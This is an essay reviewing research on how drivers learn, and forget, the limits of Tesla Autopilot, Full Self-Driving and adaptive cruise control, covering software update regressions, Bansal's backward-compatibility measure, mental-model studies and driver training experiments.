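The same car can behave differently on the same stretch of road even when its software hasn't changed. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) tested three 2018 Model 3s from a North Carolina car-sharing service in March 2020. All three ran Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. One person did all the driving, in daylight under similar conditions. Before each trial, the driver parked, got out, locked the car and started again.

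In the highway test, each car made ten runs at 70 mph, five in each direction, over 5.2-mile sections of the same interstate. The researchers recorded when the car prompted the driver to hold the wheel, which according to Tesla should have happened about every 25 seconds. On a closed track, they also tested a shifted lane, an unintended lane departure and an S-shaped curve.

Bauchwitz and Cummings concluded that the performance of the computer vision was "extremely variable". This variation probably explained some, but not all, of the delays in alerting drivers whose hands were off the wheel. A car could perform best on the extreme curves, while the driver ignored its takeover requests, and worst at the apparently simple task of detecting that it was leaving its lane.

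*ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that used cars of the same make and model, with an orange cone as the obstacle. In many trials the car detected and labelled the cone but did nothing to avoid it. In many others it didn't recognise the cone at all. A driver who saw a cone on the screen could not conclude that the car would avoid it, or even that the screen would show the next cone.

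Some of what looks like chance may have a cause that the driver can't easily see, which makes it hard for the driver to tell the two apart. For example, the group's earlier work found a possible link between the sun's position and delays in handing control back after the lane markings ran out.

These were old cars with old software, but testers at the firm AMCI described a similar pattern after driving a Model 3 with Full Self-Driving in 2024. AMCI's director of testing, Guy Mangiamele, says in The Truth About Cars' *Tesla FSD Works Well Most of the Time* that it is disconcerting to watch the car handle a spot many times "only to have it inexplicably fail the next time". The testers had to intervene about once every 13 miles.

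This variation makes trial and error, the most natural way to learn a system's limits, less reliable. If a car fails on a certain bend once in every 20 passes, a driver has a 60% chance of seeing ten passes in a row without a failure. Even 100 clean passes rule out only failure rates above about 3% (at 95% confidence). At a 3% failure rate, a commuter who takes the bend 400 times a year would see about a dozen failures.

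It also makes regressions hard to identify. Two early owners of version 15 reported that their cars tried to park in a disabled bay. The update changed how the car chooses a parking space, so this may be a regression, but the old version might have done the same on another day.

### Changes in roads and traffic

Edge cases can change even when the car doesn't, because roads change. Lane markings wear off, and a road crew can shift a lane overnight. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users' reasons for taking over included construction, non-standard lane widths, and missing or inconsistent lane markings.

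*Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) measures the effect of faint lane markings on lane-keeping assistance in production cars from makers including Toyota, Honda and Hyundai. It counts "silent seconds", in which nobody was in control and the system gave no warning. Low-contrast markings accounted for 18% of driving time but 31% of silent seconds, so silent seconds were about twice as common there as elsewhere. The car's position in the lane varied by an extra 4 to 8 centimetres after a silent second, whatever the markings. Faint markings therefore seem to make silent seconds more frequent without making each one worse.

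These figures compare different roads, so they don't prove that a single road becomes riskier as its paint fades, though it very likely does. Roads can also improve, and a driver who learned to distrust the car on a worn stretch may keep taking over there for months after a crew repaints it. Drivers can notice this kind of change more easily than the others because they can see the paint, whereas a car that received an update last night looks the same as one that didn't.

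### Taking a better system into harder conditions

An improvement can also lead people to use the system where they used to drive by hand. In a small example from version 15, Bike Rack Mode lets owners turn the system on with a rack on the towbar. The car then pulls over near the destination and won't reverse, so after a trip that the car has driven by itself, the driver has to back into a space with the rack sticking out behind and the reversing chimes and warnings off.

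Unofficial spread is harder to document. Reuters cites research showing that motorists often avoid driver-assistance systems in complicated traffic because the technology feels unsafe, and reports that people use Full Self-Driving mostly on highways. If feeling unsafe is what keeps drivers from using it in town, they will probably use a smoother version there more. This is an inference, since drivers won't necessarily use a system everywhere once it feels safe.

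An example with invented figures shows how the shift could increase the number of interventions. Suppose a system needs an intervention every 10,000 miles on motorways and every 1,000 miles in town, and its owner uses it for 11,000 motorway miles and 1,000 town miles a year. The owner has to intervene about twice a year. An update then halves both failure rates, and the owner is impressed enough to split the 12,000 miles evenly between motorways and town. The total rises to more than three interventions a year, nearly all of them in town. Although the system fails half as often per mile on each type of road, the owner has more failures to catch, in less familiar places. The owner isn't necessarily less safe, because driving those extra town miles by hand also carried risks.

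### Measuring compatibility

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure how far an update disrupts what a user has learned. In their opening example, a doctor works for a year with software that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital, and learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting its predictions for them. Bansal and colleagues name Tesla's over-the-air Autopilot updates as a similar problem.

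Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

Suppose there are 100 equally common driving situations. The old version of the automation handles 90 of them, and the driver has learned to cover the other 10. The new version handles 95, but the five it fails to handle are all among the 90 that the old version handled.

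| Situations | Old version | New version | What the driver expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Handles | Handles | The car will cope |
| 10 | Fails | Handles | To step in |
| 5 | Handles | Fails | The car will cope |

Compatibility is 85/90, or about 94%. The car's accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%, but the driver and car together used to handle all 100 situations and may now handle only 95. The driver still watches for errors in the ten situations the car has learned to handle, but not in the five where it now fails. A different update might also reach 95% by keeping the original 90 correct and fixing five of the ten failures. Its compatibility would be 100%, and the driver would already be covering the five remaining failures.

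The workshop version of the paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes an experiment on this effect. Online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects were defective, with help from an AI adviser called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

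Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Teams did better than before if the remaining errors fit the old pattern (for example, only small blue squares). If the update introduced new errors, they did worse than teams that had received no update, because the workers had to relearn the pattern.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. Every model improved, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. The standard training objective rewards correct answers regardless of whether the previous version also got them right.

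The percentages come from small models with a very small first training set, so they don't predict how a driving network would score. In the game, Marvin's errors followed one simple rule and the workers got feedback after every round, so they could relearn much faster than a driver whose car fails rarely and in many ways. But a driver can see the road and may catch an unexpected failure, while the workers had no way to spot a bad answer on sight.

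### When improvement outweighs regressions

If the new version fails half as often, it may seem fussy to worry about where the failures fall. Whether it matters depends on how much worse drivers are at catching surprises than at catching failures they expect. An update removes some failures that the driver expected and adds some that the driver doesn't. It reduces the number of uncaught failures when

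fixes × share of expected failures missed > regressions × share of surprises missed.

The figures in this table are assumptions.

| Expected failures missed | Surprises missed | Fixes needed for each regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | More than 20 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 | More than 4 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | More than 1 |

The worked example has ten fixes and five regressions, or two fixes for each regression, so the update is worthwhile only in the last row. If the driver always caught all ten old failures, the fixes would save the driver effort but prevent no crashes, so no number of fixes could make up for one uncaught regression.

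A 25-fold improvement would cut 100 failures to four. Even if all four were new, there would be 25 fixes for each regression, which is enough for every row of the table. So if Tesla's claim is true and refers to failures of this kind, version 15 could well be worth having despite its regressions. This assumes that the new failures are no more dangerous than the old ones and that drivers watch as closely as before. A claim of 25-fold safety might lead them to watch less closely.

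The last row also describes failures so rare that the driver never learned to expect them. Because the driver has no useful expectation for an update to disrupt, any net reduction in these failures helps. Compatibility matters most for common situations on familiar roads, where the driver has good reason to trust the car because it has handled them hundreds of times without failing.

### Making updates easier to supervise

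A maker can look for regressions by replaying stored situations through each new version before releasing it. It could give more weight to failures that drivers are likely to miss, instead of counting all failures equally. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, the new version in the worked example, with its five surprises, would leave one uncaught failure. A more modest version that kept the original 90 and fixed only two would handle 92 situations, but the driver would expect all eight of its failures and miss an average of 0.08 failures, making it about twelve times safer for as long as the driver's expectations stayed the same.

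The weights are hard to get. Records of where drivers habitually take over are a rough guide, but they are only indirect evidence of what drivers expect. Expectations also vary between people, and a new owner who starts with version 15 has none from version 14. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends Bansal's method by fitting the measure to each user, but a carmaker is unlikely to maintain a separate driving network for every customer.

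Developers can also discourage regressions during training. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective that applies only to cases the old version got right, so new errors are penalized more than old ones. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could require a substantial loss. Training the new model to copy the old one would be a mistake, because it would tend to copy the old errors too.

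Better release notes would take less work. Tesla's entry for speed cameras describes what triggers the slowdown, how to cancel it and what the car will store. An entry on performance could be as specific, such as "brakes later than before for stationary vehicles" or "no longer reliable on unmarked roundabouts". A maker can't list regressions it hasn't found and may not want to advertise those it has. But if it releases a version with a regression it found in testing, drivers need to know about that more than about better pothole detection.

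Since even good notes will be incomplete, drivers should supervise more closely for a while after an update, especially in places where they have come to relax. The car could prompt them, or its maker could tighten driver monitoring for the first few weeks. Version 15 instead made monitoring less strict in its faster driving profiles. A fixed number of days would suit few people, because the period should depend on how often the driver has passed each familiar spot since the update. Ten passes without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about one in four, so a smaller regression could go unnoticed.

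Frequent updates also make such a period hard to sustain. The last build of version 14 before the new release was numbered 14.3.13, and a driver who had to restart the period with every small revision would soon give up. Feng notes that software can change while drivers are still revising their expectations of it, and calls for long-term studies that include changes in the car's abilities. Such studies could show which updates need closer supervision and for how long.

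## How drivers learn a system's limits by using it

Trial and error on the road is one of drivers' preferred ways to learn about advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022, *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*). Few drivers deliberately test the system. They use it on ordinary trips, and occasionally it does something they didn't expect. Failures are rare and updates are frequent, so drivers have little to learn from, but several research groups have followed them over weeks or months to see how much they learn anyway.

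### Belief, confidence, trust and reliance

A driver's mental model includes beliefs about what the system is for, how it works, what it is doing now, and where it fails. These beliefs can be accurate or badly wrong. Confidence is how sure the driver is of them. Trust is an attitude towards the system, roughly a willingness to leave the job to it. Reliance is what the driver does, such as watching the road or reading a message as the car approaches a row of cones.

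A driver's beliefs about a system, confidence in those beliefs, trust in the system and reactions can be inconsistent with one another. Someone may believe correctly that the car fails to detect cones, feel unsure about it, trust the car anyway, and still brake in time because they happened to be looking. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted when the cruise control failed, but found no effect of trust in the system. With only 26 drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of trust.

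Researchers usually measure drivers' mental models with a questionnaire. Carney and colleagues asked drivers to judge 20 statements about adaptive cruise control as true or false, and to predict what the car would do in three traffic scenarios. One statement was that the system reacts to stationary objects such as a construction cone, which is false of a typical system. Questionnaires are quick to score and easy to repeat, but each statement reminds the driver of the hazard. A driver who ticks "false" after reading the word "cone" might not think of cones on the motorway. Drivers can also get about half of the true-or-false statements right by guessing.

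Using one answer key for every car is also a problem, because adaptive cruise control differs between makes. An owner whose car brakes for stationary objects would lose a mark for correctly saying that it does. Some owners may not know which systems they have, a problem that Mohammad, Kim and colleagues address in *Do I have it?*.

Interviews can reveal the reasons behind an answer. For *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) asked nine drivers what the car would do in various situations and followed up with questions such as "Why do you think so?". Eight of the nine said that drivers shouldn't use the system on icy roads, mainly because the car wouldn't be able to see the lane markings. All eight would have been correct on a questionnaire. But that reason doesn't account for the loss of grip, so some of them might still turn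 the system on when the road is icy and the lines are clear. However, a person who has never thought about roundabouts may make up an answer during the interview.

Drivers' behaviour is harder to fake than what they say. *Advanced vehicle technology* describes a simulator experiment with 78 drivers, in which those with more accurate mental models of adaptive cruise control looked at the road ahead more often early on. But a driver may also look at the road out of nervousness or habit. To see how drivers react to a rare failure, researchers also have to stage one, normally in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt.

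### What drivers read first and what they meet later

Before drivers use a system, they have expectations of it from advertising, friends or the manual. In an experiment published in 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems varied this initial information and tracked how the drivers' expectations changed with use. The 51 drivers, in three matched groups of 17, all used the same simulated adaptive cruise control. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes the experiment in more detail.

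One group of drivers read a correct description of the system, another read an idealised description that left out its problems, and the rest read about the real problems and others that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks.

The drivers worked on a visual side task while driving. Beggiato counted how often they completed it, assuming that drivers who expect trouble will pause the task. This let him measure what drivers were ready for without asking them.

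| What the drivers had read | Trust and acceptance | Side task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct description | Rose steadily | Eased off when a known problem might arise |
| Real problems left out | Fell and did not recover | Eased off only after meeting the problem once |
| Extra problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose | Caution about the extra problems had faded by the second drive |

With use, the beliefs of all three groups moved towards those of the correctly informed drivers. This is good evidence that people can learn a system's limits by encountering them, even when their initial beliefs are wrong. A single encounter was enough to change how the misled drivers behaved. However, the conditions made learning easier, because the drivers used the same system on the same track each time and the problems came up often enough to notice.

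Beggiato regards the misled drivers' loss of trust as harmful, and it is harmful if they give up a useful system. But their trust also fell because they had discovered real problems with the system. Drivers who knew about the same problems beforehand did not lose trust when they encountered them, so the surprise seems to have reduced trust more than the failures themselves did.

Drivers' fading expectation of the extra problems is harder to interpret. This cruise control didn't have those problems, so the drivers who stopped expecting them ended up with more accurate beliefs. But forgetting a limit becomes dangerous when the limit is real and the driver hasn't encountered it yet.

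In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drive a car with adaptive cruise control on real roads, ten times along the same route over two months. Limits that the drivers had read about but did not experience tended to drop out of their mental models. The study's questionnaire doesn't show whether the drivers had forgotten the warnings or decided they weren't true. This matters because a reminder should help someone who has forgotten a warning but may not persuade someone who has stopped believing it.

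The drivers' learning followed the power law of learning, meaning they learned less from each drive than from the one before. For example, if errors fall in proportion to one over the square root of the number of drives, they halve by the fourth drive and halve again by the sixteenth. In the study, learning, trust and acceptance all levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and three and a half hours at the wheel.

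Ten trips along the same road offer few new situations after the first few, so a driver's learning curve would flatten even if the driver still had most of the limits of adaptive cruise control to discover. The levelling-off mainly shows that the driver has learned the limits that route reveals, so it is not good evidence that people can learn the system's limits in an afternoon.

### Six months with a new car

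Carney and colleagues followed people driving their own cars, in one of two studies that the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, carried out with university partners. They recruited 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks, and 37 provided enough data to analyse. Participants answered the questionnaire six times over 24 weeks and rated their confidence in each true-or-false answer.

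The average score rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, but chance could plausibly explain the difference (p = 0.08). Drivers already knew what the system did and scored nearly 90% on those questions throughout. Any improvement came from the 15 questions about limits, where the average rose from 57.5% to 65.9%, or a little more than one extra correct answer. Most of that gain came in the first month, and the score on these questions rose by only 1.4 percentage points between weeks 4 and 24.

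Drivers' confidence kept rising, from 70.6% to 84.1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the knowledge scores because the confidence scale starts at 25%, for "no confidence". The two changes can be compared by dividing each average change by the standard deviation of individual changes. Calculated this way from the published statistics, knowledge improved by about 0.3 standard deviations, a small and uncertain gain, while confidence rose by about 0.75.

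Drivers also varied widely around the average. Carney and colleagues used a clustering method to sort them into four groups, and the starting values in this table are calculated from the changes they report.

| Group at week 24 | Drivers | Score, start to end | Confidence, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and confident | 10 | 75% to 91% | 74% to 94% |
| Strong but unconfident | 8 | 63% to 88% | 72% to 75% |
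| Weak but confident | 12 | 71% to 67% | 71% to 90% |
| Weak and unconfident | 7 | 63% to 52% | 62% to 71% |

According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet (2022), drivers "high in knowledge" improved while those low in knowledge did not. The groups reflect final scores, so this does not mean that only drivers who began with good knowledge learned. Drivers with high knowledge but low confidence began at 63%, level with the group that finished last, and made the largest gain.

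Sorting drivers by their final scores also exaggerates the contrast. Even if nobody had learned anything and scores had varied only by chance, the drivers who finished high would appear to have improved and the others to have declined. Some of the difference is probably real, because individual changes had a spread of about 22 percentage points, compared with the 14 or so expected if each answer on both tests had a 70% chance of being right. But the data can't show who will learn from experience, and Carney and colleagues say they don't know why some drivers improved and others did not.

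The weak but confident group is the most worrying. These 12 drivers, about a third of the sample, started with average knowledge and average confidence. Six months later they knew no more but were much more confident in what they knew, which left them little reason to open the manual.

At the end of the six months, 27 of the drivers took a simulator test using an adaptive cruise control modelled on the 2019 Toyota RAV4's. Covid restrictions kept most of the others away. The analysis covered three edge cases that the system did not respond to. In the first, the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a slow motorcycle, and the driver's own car sped up towards it. In the second, the lane change revealed roadworks. In the third, the vehicle ahead drifted towards the shoulder and the system lost track of it. Carney and colleagues measured how soon each driver braked or steered.

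Questionnaire scores did not predict these response times in any of the three cases. Knowledge may still help, because with 27 drivers a correlation must reach about 0.38 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate link. The simulator may also have behaved differently from the car each driver had spent six months getting used to. Nobody took the driving test at the start, so we can't tell whether the drivers had got better at handling edge cases.

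Carney and colleagues then compared the owners with two groups from an earlier experiment. One group had strong mental models after screening and extensive training, and the other had weak models and little training. The owners' knowledge fell between the two. They responded about as quickly as the trained drivers to the drifting vehicle but more slowly to the motorcycle. *Longer-term exposure vs training* (2022), the journal version of the study, likewise concludes that exposure left drivers with weaker mental models than training did.

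Across all three groups, drivers who scored higher tended to respond faster in every edge case. Carney and colleagues take this as support for a link between knowledge and performance. There may well be one, but pooling the groups weakens the evidence because the trained drivers both scored higher and reacted sooner. Something else about their training or selection could have made them faster.

### More edge cases in fewer hours

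Drivers may meet very few edge cases in six months of ordinary driving. The AAA Foundation's other study, *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), tested what happens when drivers meet many of them in a short time. The 16 participants had little or no experience of adaptive cruise control. Each drove in a simulator four times, at least five days apart, and met five staged events per drive.

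All 16 drivers met three "routine" edge cases in each drive, such as fog, a roundabout or a group of cyclists. Eight of them, the "regular" group, also met two harmless events per drive, such as a bridge or a row of billboards. The other eight, the "enhanced" group, instead met two rarer edge cases, such as a vehicle straddling the lane line or an oncoming car in their lane. Over the four drives, each driver in the enhanced group therefore met 20 edge cases, compared with 12 in the regular group.

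After each drive, the participants rated 54 statements about the system. The enhanced group averaged 8.1 points out of 15 and the regular group 5.8. Group membership accounted for 29% of the variation in scores and the number of drives for 19%, both large effects by the usual conventions. The regular group needed four sessions to reach the level the enhanced group showed after one.

The enhanced group, which encountered rare edge cases, also trusted the system less (3.6 against 4.7) and found the driving more mentally demanding (3.5 against 1.9). Pradhan and colleagues can't tell whether the lower trust was an accurate response to the system's limits or an overreaction. Every drive contained five staged events, far more trouble per hour than an owner would meet, so these drivers may have become too pessimistic about ordinary roads.

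There are several reasons to be careful with the result:

- Nobody completed the survey before the first drive. With only eight people in each group, the enhanced group might have understood the system better from the start.
- The enhanced group met *more* edge cases as well as rarer ones, so the study can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of number.
- Pradhan and colleagues describe ordinary regressions and mention no adjustment for the fact that each person supplied four related scores, which could make the results look more certain than they are.
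- The scoring mixes knowledge with confidence. A person who fully agrees with a true statement earns 5 points with low confidence but 15 with high confidence, so someone could improve simply by becoming surer of answers that were already right. (The scoring does punish misplaced confidence, with up to 30 points off for a wrong answer.)

A higher questionnaire score did not mean that drivers took over more often. The enhanced group switched off the cruise control in 15.6% of the routine edge cases, against 25.8% for the regular group. The enhanced group's drivers may have become better at judging when the system would work, or the routine cases may have seemed minor after the rare ones. In the rare edge cases, they left the system on about four times out of five. That wasn't always a mistake, because a driver can sometimes steer away from a hazard with the cruise control still on.

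Laboratory work suggests that people can be quite good at learning how reliable an aid is overall. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues found that people using a simulated automatic quality-control system judged its accuracy correctly and adjusted their trust to match. But drivers also need to know which situations a car can't handle, and a driver can correctly judge that it handles 99% of situations without knowing which ones make up the other 1%.

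### Two Tesla systems and two kinds of strain

Those experiments tested adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver. Partial automation leaves the driver much less to do. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022 about the company's two partial automation systems, and reported the results in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Autopilot was meant mainly for motorways. Full Self-Driving Beta, an early form of today's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also drove in towns, and Tesla acknowledged that it was unfinished.

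Drivers described becoming complacent with Autopilot as they gained experience, relaxing their hands, feet and eyes. Some let their minds wander, some hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car would register a hand, and some fell asleep. With the Beta system, drivers described being constantly ready for the car to do something dangerous, which they found stressful and tiring.

The contrast fits the idea that people relax with a system that rarely fails and stay alert with one that fails often. But other differences between the two systems could also explain it. The drivers had used Autopilot for 27 months on average and the Beta system for only 8, which gave them less time to relax with the Beta. City streets demand more attention than motorways in any car. Tesla had also emailed Beta users to say that the system might "do the wrong thing at the worst time" and to warn them not to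 become complacent, which could have caused some of the strain.

The people interviewed were not typical drivers either. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited them through Tesla forums and social media, 91% were men, and Tesla had chosen the Beta users partly for their high safety scores. One researcher coded all the interviews. Full Self-Driving has changed greatly since 2022, so the strain drivers reported then may be a poor guide to supervising it in 2026. If smoother driving makes drivers complacent, today's Full Self-Driving users may have more in common with the Autopilot users of 2022.

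Drivers can become complacent without changing their beliefs about the system. Someone who hangs a weight on the steering wheel knows that the car requires a hand there. Nordhoff and colleagues distinguish such deliberate violations from misunderstandings, such as using Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it. Uneventful driving could therefore alter a driver's habits but not their questionnaire answers.

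Salehi and colleagues interviewed nine drivers who had used a Tesla Model S with an older version of Autopilot for a week of commuting, only on a divided highway. Asked about town driving, just two correctly said that none of the car's systems would respond to roundabouts, intersections or red lights. Four believed that the car could handle all three, one thought that it could handle roundabouts and red lights, and two didn't know. Because the drivers weren't interviewed before that week, we can't tell whether the four got their belief from smooth highway driving or already held it.

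The same 103 Tesla drivers also explained why they took over from the automation. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* reports that some did so because they expected the car to fail, and others avoided using it on unfamiliar roads where they had no experience of how it would behave. Drivers also took over from the Beta system for a few reasons that had little to do with its limits, such as being in a hurry, being embarrassed in front of other road users by its hesitant driving, or having a passenger who was uncomfortable. Some turned it on briefly after an update to find out what it could now do, which is about the only deliberate experimenting in any of these studies.

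### When drivers learn limits and when they stop expecting them

These findings can be read as showing both that drivers learn a system's limits from experience and that months without trouble lead them to believe it has no limits worth worrying about. Both can be true of the same driver, even though they seem contradictory, because people learn the limits they encounter and forget the others.

Part of that second process is perfectly rational. Suppose a driver has read that the car may fail to brake for stopped vehicles and gives this warning a probability *p* of being true of their own car. If it is true, the car fails in a share *f* of such encounters. After *n* encounters in which the car braked properly, the driver's belief in the warning should be:

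p × (1 − f)ⁿ ÷ [p × (1 − f)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

A driver might be 80% sure that a warning about stopped vehicles is true, then see the car brake for five of them in a row. If a real limit would make the car fail half the time, the driver's belief in the warning should drop to 11%. If it would make the car fail one time in twenty, that belief should drop only to 76%. Five successes are therefore strong evidence against a frequent failure but almost no evidence against an occasional one. A driver who thinks of a limit as something the car "can't do" will tend to revise their belief as if failures were frequent, when they are actually occasional.

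If the driver has met no stopped vehicles, *n* is zero and belief should stay at 80%, however far they have driven. But the drivers on Beggiato's test route lost belief in the limits without any relevant evidence, which looks more like forgetting than inference.

Drivers learn best from a failure when it is frequent, easy to see and mild enough to survive, and when they can tell what caused it. Hard braking for no reason under the same bridge every morning meets all these conditions except perhaps the last. Carney and colleagues cite a road study by Novakazi and colleagues (2020), which combined driving data from 132 people with 12 interviews and found that situations that challenged drivers' understanding helped them form a suitable mental model. Some of the Tesla drivers, by contrast, described Autopilot switching itself off at random. They noticed the failure but couldn't connect it to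 anything on the road, so they didn't learn a specific limit from it.

Drivers are most likely to forget a system's limits when failures are rare, come without an alert, and seldom happen on the roads they use every day. Better systems create these conditions more often. Complacency could then reinforce itself, because a driver who has stopped watching will also miss the small errors that might have restored some caution, such as a drift towards the lane line that the car corrects by itself. None of these studies tested that loop directly, but it would help explain why drivers' confidence in the six-month study kept rising after they had nearly stopped learning.

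A careful driver who always takes over before a roadworks zone stays safe but never finds out whether the car could have handled it. The driver will keep taking over even if an update has fixed the car's trouble with roadworks, or if it never had any. Waiting to see what the car does would answer the question, but at 110 km/h it may leave too little time to stop.

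## Teaching drivers the limits before they meet them

Teaching can prepare drivers for a failure that they might not meet in ordinary driving for years, or might first meet at 110 km/h. Drivers now get such lessons from manuals and dealer briefings, lists of failure conditions, practice with staged failures, and other drivers. They have to remember a lesson until they need it, which may be months later. The lesson should also transfer, meaning that it helps in situations it didn't include, because no course can cover thousands of rare failures one at a time.

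### Manuals and dealer briefings

Manuals for cars on sale warn about conditions such as steep gradients, icy roads and tunnel entrances. The evidence on whether reading them helps is mixed. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) in which manuals did not seem to help people decide correctly when to take over from a partially automated car. In an experiment on conditional automation by Zhou and colleagues (2021), teaching drivers the limits beforehand made their first takeover faster and more likely to succeed. But the benefit shrank after a few takeover requests, because drivers forgot what they had learned. This fits the earlier finding that drivers forget limits they have read about but never encountered.

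Dealers and carmakers give drivers little further instruction. In *Exploring Learning Paths* (Mamun and Mueller, 2024), ten users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving described how they had learned to use it, and all ten said the company had given them no more than a brief walkthrough or release notes. Drivers may not want more briefings, since those in focus groups run by the AAA Foundation rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff. The Foundation thought interactive training inside the car was a more promising way to engage drivers in formal instruction, but engagement doesn't guarantee that they will remember it.

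Drivers also learn about automation from advertising, which may contradict the manual. According to Digital Trends' *Tesla posts exaggerate self-driving capacity, safety regulators say*, the US road-safety regulator warned Tesla that its website and social media posts made false promises about Full Self-Driving.

Manser, Campbell and colleagues, in *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, measured how much drivers learn from a short briefing. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they recruited 48 Texas drivers with no experience of partial or conditional automation. Each drove four times in a simulator, twice with a Level 3 system and twice with a Level 4 system. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe state without the driver's help.

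Half the drivers had a display that showed only whether the system was on. The other half had an icon that also turned yellow, flashed and beeped when the system had difficulty, for example with dirty lane markings or a motorcycle ahead. In these situations the Level 3 car wandered in its lane or followed too closely, while the Level 4 car drove normally. The drivers answered the same questionnaire at the start, after a training video, and after each drive.

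The video raised the average score for knowledge of the system from 43.5% to 60.7%, and much of that gain was in knowing how to work the controls. The average on the three questions about operating the system, such as how to turn it on, rose from 30.4% to 64.9%. If all 11 questions counted equally, those three account for more than half of the overall gain.

The extra warnings made no difference to the scores (p = 0.93). The yellow icon signaled a problem without identifying it, and drivers had only two 15-minute drives with each system to work out what it meant. The quality of the automation mattered more. After the second drive with each system, drivers scored 73.8% on the Level 4 car and 58.0% on the Level 3 car. A car that copes with everything may be easier to describe.

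### Giving the reason after each takeover

Matsuo and colleagues tested a way to keep teaching drivers after they have finished with the manual. Their simulated Level 3 car drove at 80 km/h and could not handle curves with a radius below 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. It issued a takeover request ten seconds before reaching either limit.

The 45 participants, aged 22 to 28, first read a manual that gave both limits and their thresholds, along with other limits that never came up. Each then made 13 practice drives, which often combined a bend with fog so that the cause of a takeover request was ambiguous. A third heard only "Take over!" Another third also heard the trigger, such as "Thick fog, take over!" The rest heard the trigger and, after switching the system back on, a ten-second explanation. The explanation for fog was that the system has difficulty recognising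 lanes and vehicles when visibility is 40 metres or less.

On the fourteenth drive, the car approached a sharp bend in clear weather and issued no takeover request. The system switched off at its limit, and a driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. Afterwards, the participants took a test on which of the 13 practice situations the system could handle.

| What drivers heard in practice | Median test score, out of 13 | Took over before the system switched off | Crashed |
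|---|---|---|---|
| "Take over!" | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| The trigger | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| The trigger, then the reason | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Naming the trigger improved test scores but hardly changed what drivers did at the bend. Adding the reason seems to have changed both, without increasing the workload that drivers reported. The evidence that the reason itself had an effect is weaker than it looks in the table, because a difference at least as large as six crashes versus one would occur by chance about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Across all 45 drivers, those with better test scores tended to take over earlier, but the relationship was only moderate (a rank correlation of 0.35).

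The experiment didn't test transfer, because every driver had met a clear bend of the same radius four drives earlier. It also didn't test retention, because it took place in one two-hour session. Participants had no film or book to occupy them, though real Level 3 users might. A driver absorbed in a book wouldn't see the bend coming, however well they understood the limits.

Still, manuals may not be enough. Nearly half of the 15 drivers in the first row of the table crashed, even though they had read the exact threshold for a sharp curve less than two hours earlier and had responded to eight takeover requests since.

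### Lists of limits or a lesson in responsibility

According to DeGuzman's 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, most driver training for these systems teaches a list of limits. Such a list is easy to produce and to test drivers on, but it may be too long for them to learn and remember.

DeGuzman first surveyed North American drivers about adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. Among those who had used such systems, knowing more about the systems' limits made no significant difference to how much they trusted them or intended to rely on them. DeGuzman then made two kinds of training video, one that taught the limits and one that stressed the driver's responsibility while the system is on.

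An online comparison found few differences between training on the driver's responsibility and training on the system's limits, though interviews suggested that the list of limits might discourage newcomers from using the systems. The difference was clearer in a driving simulator, where drivers who had watched the responsibility video took fewer long glances at a side task and took over sooner when a conflict with other traffic developed. The video on limits brought no such benefit. The simulated car already reminded drivers to watch the road.

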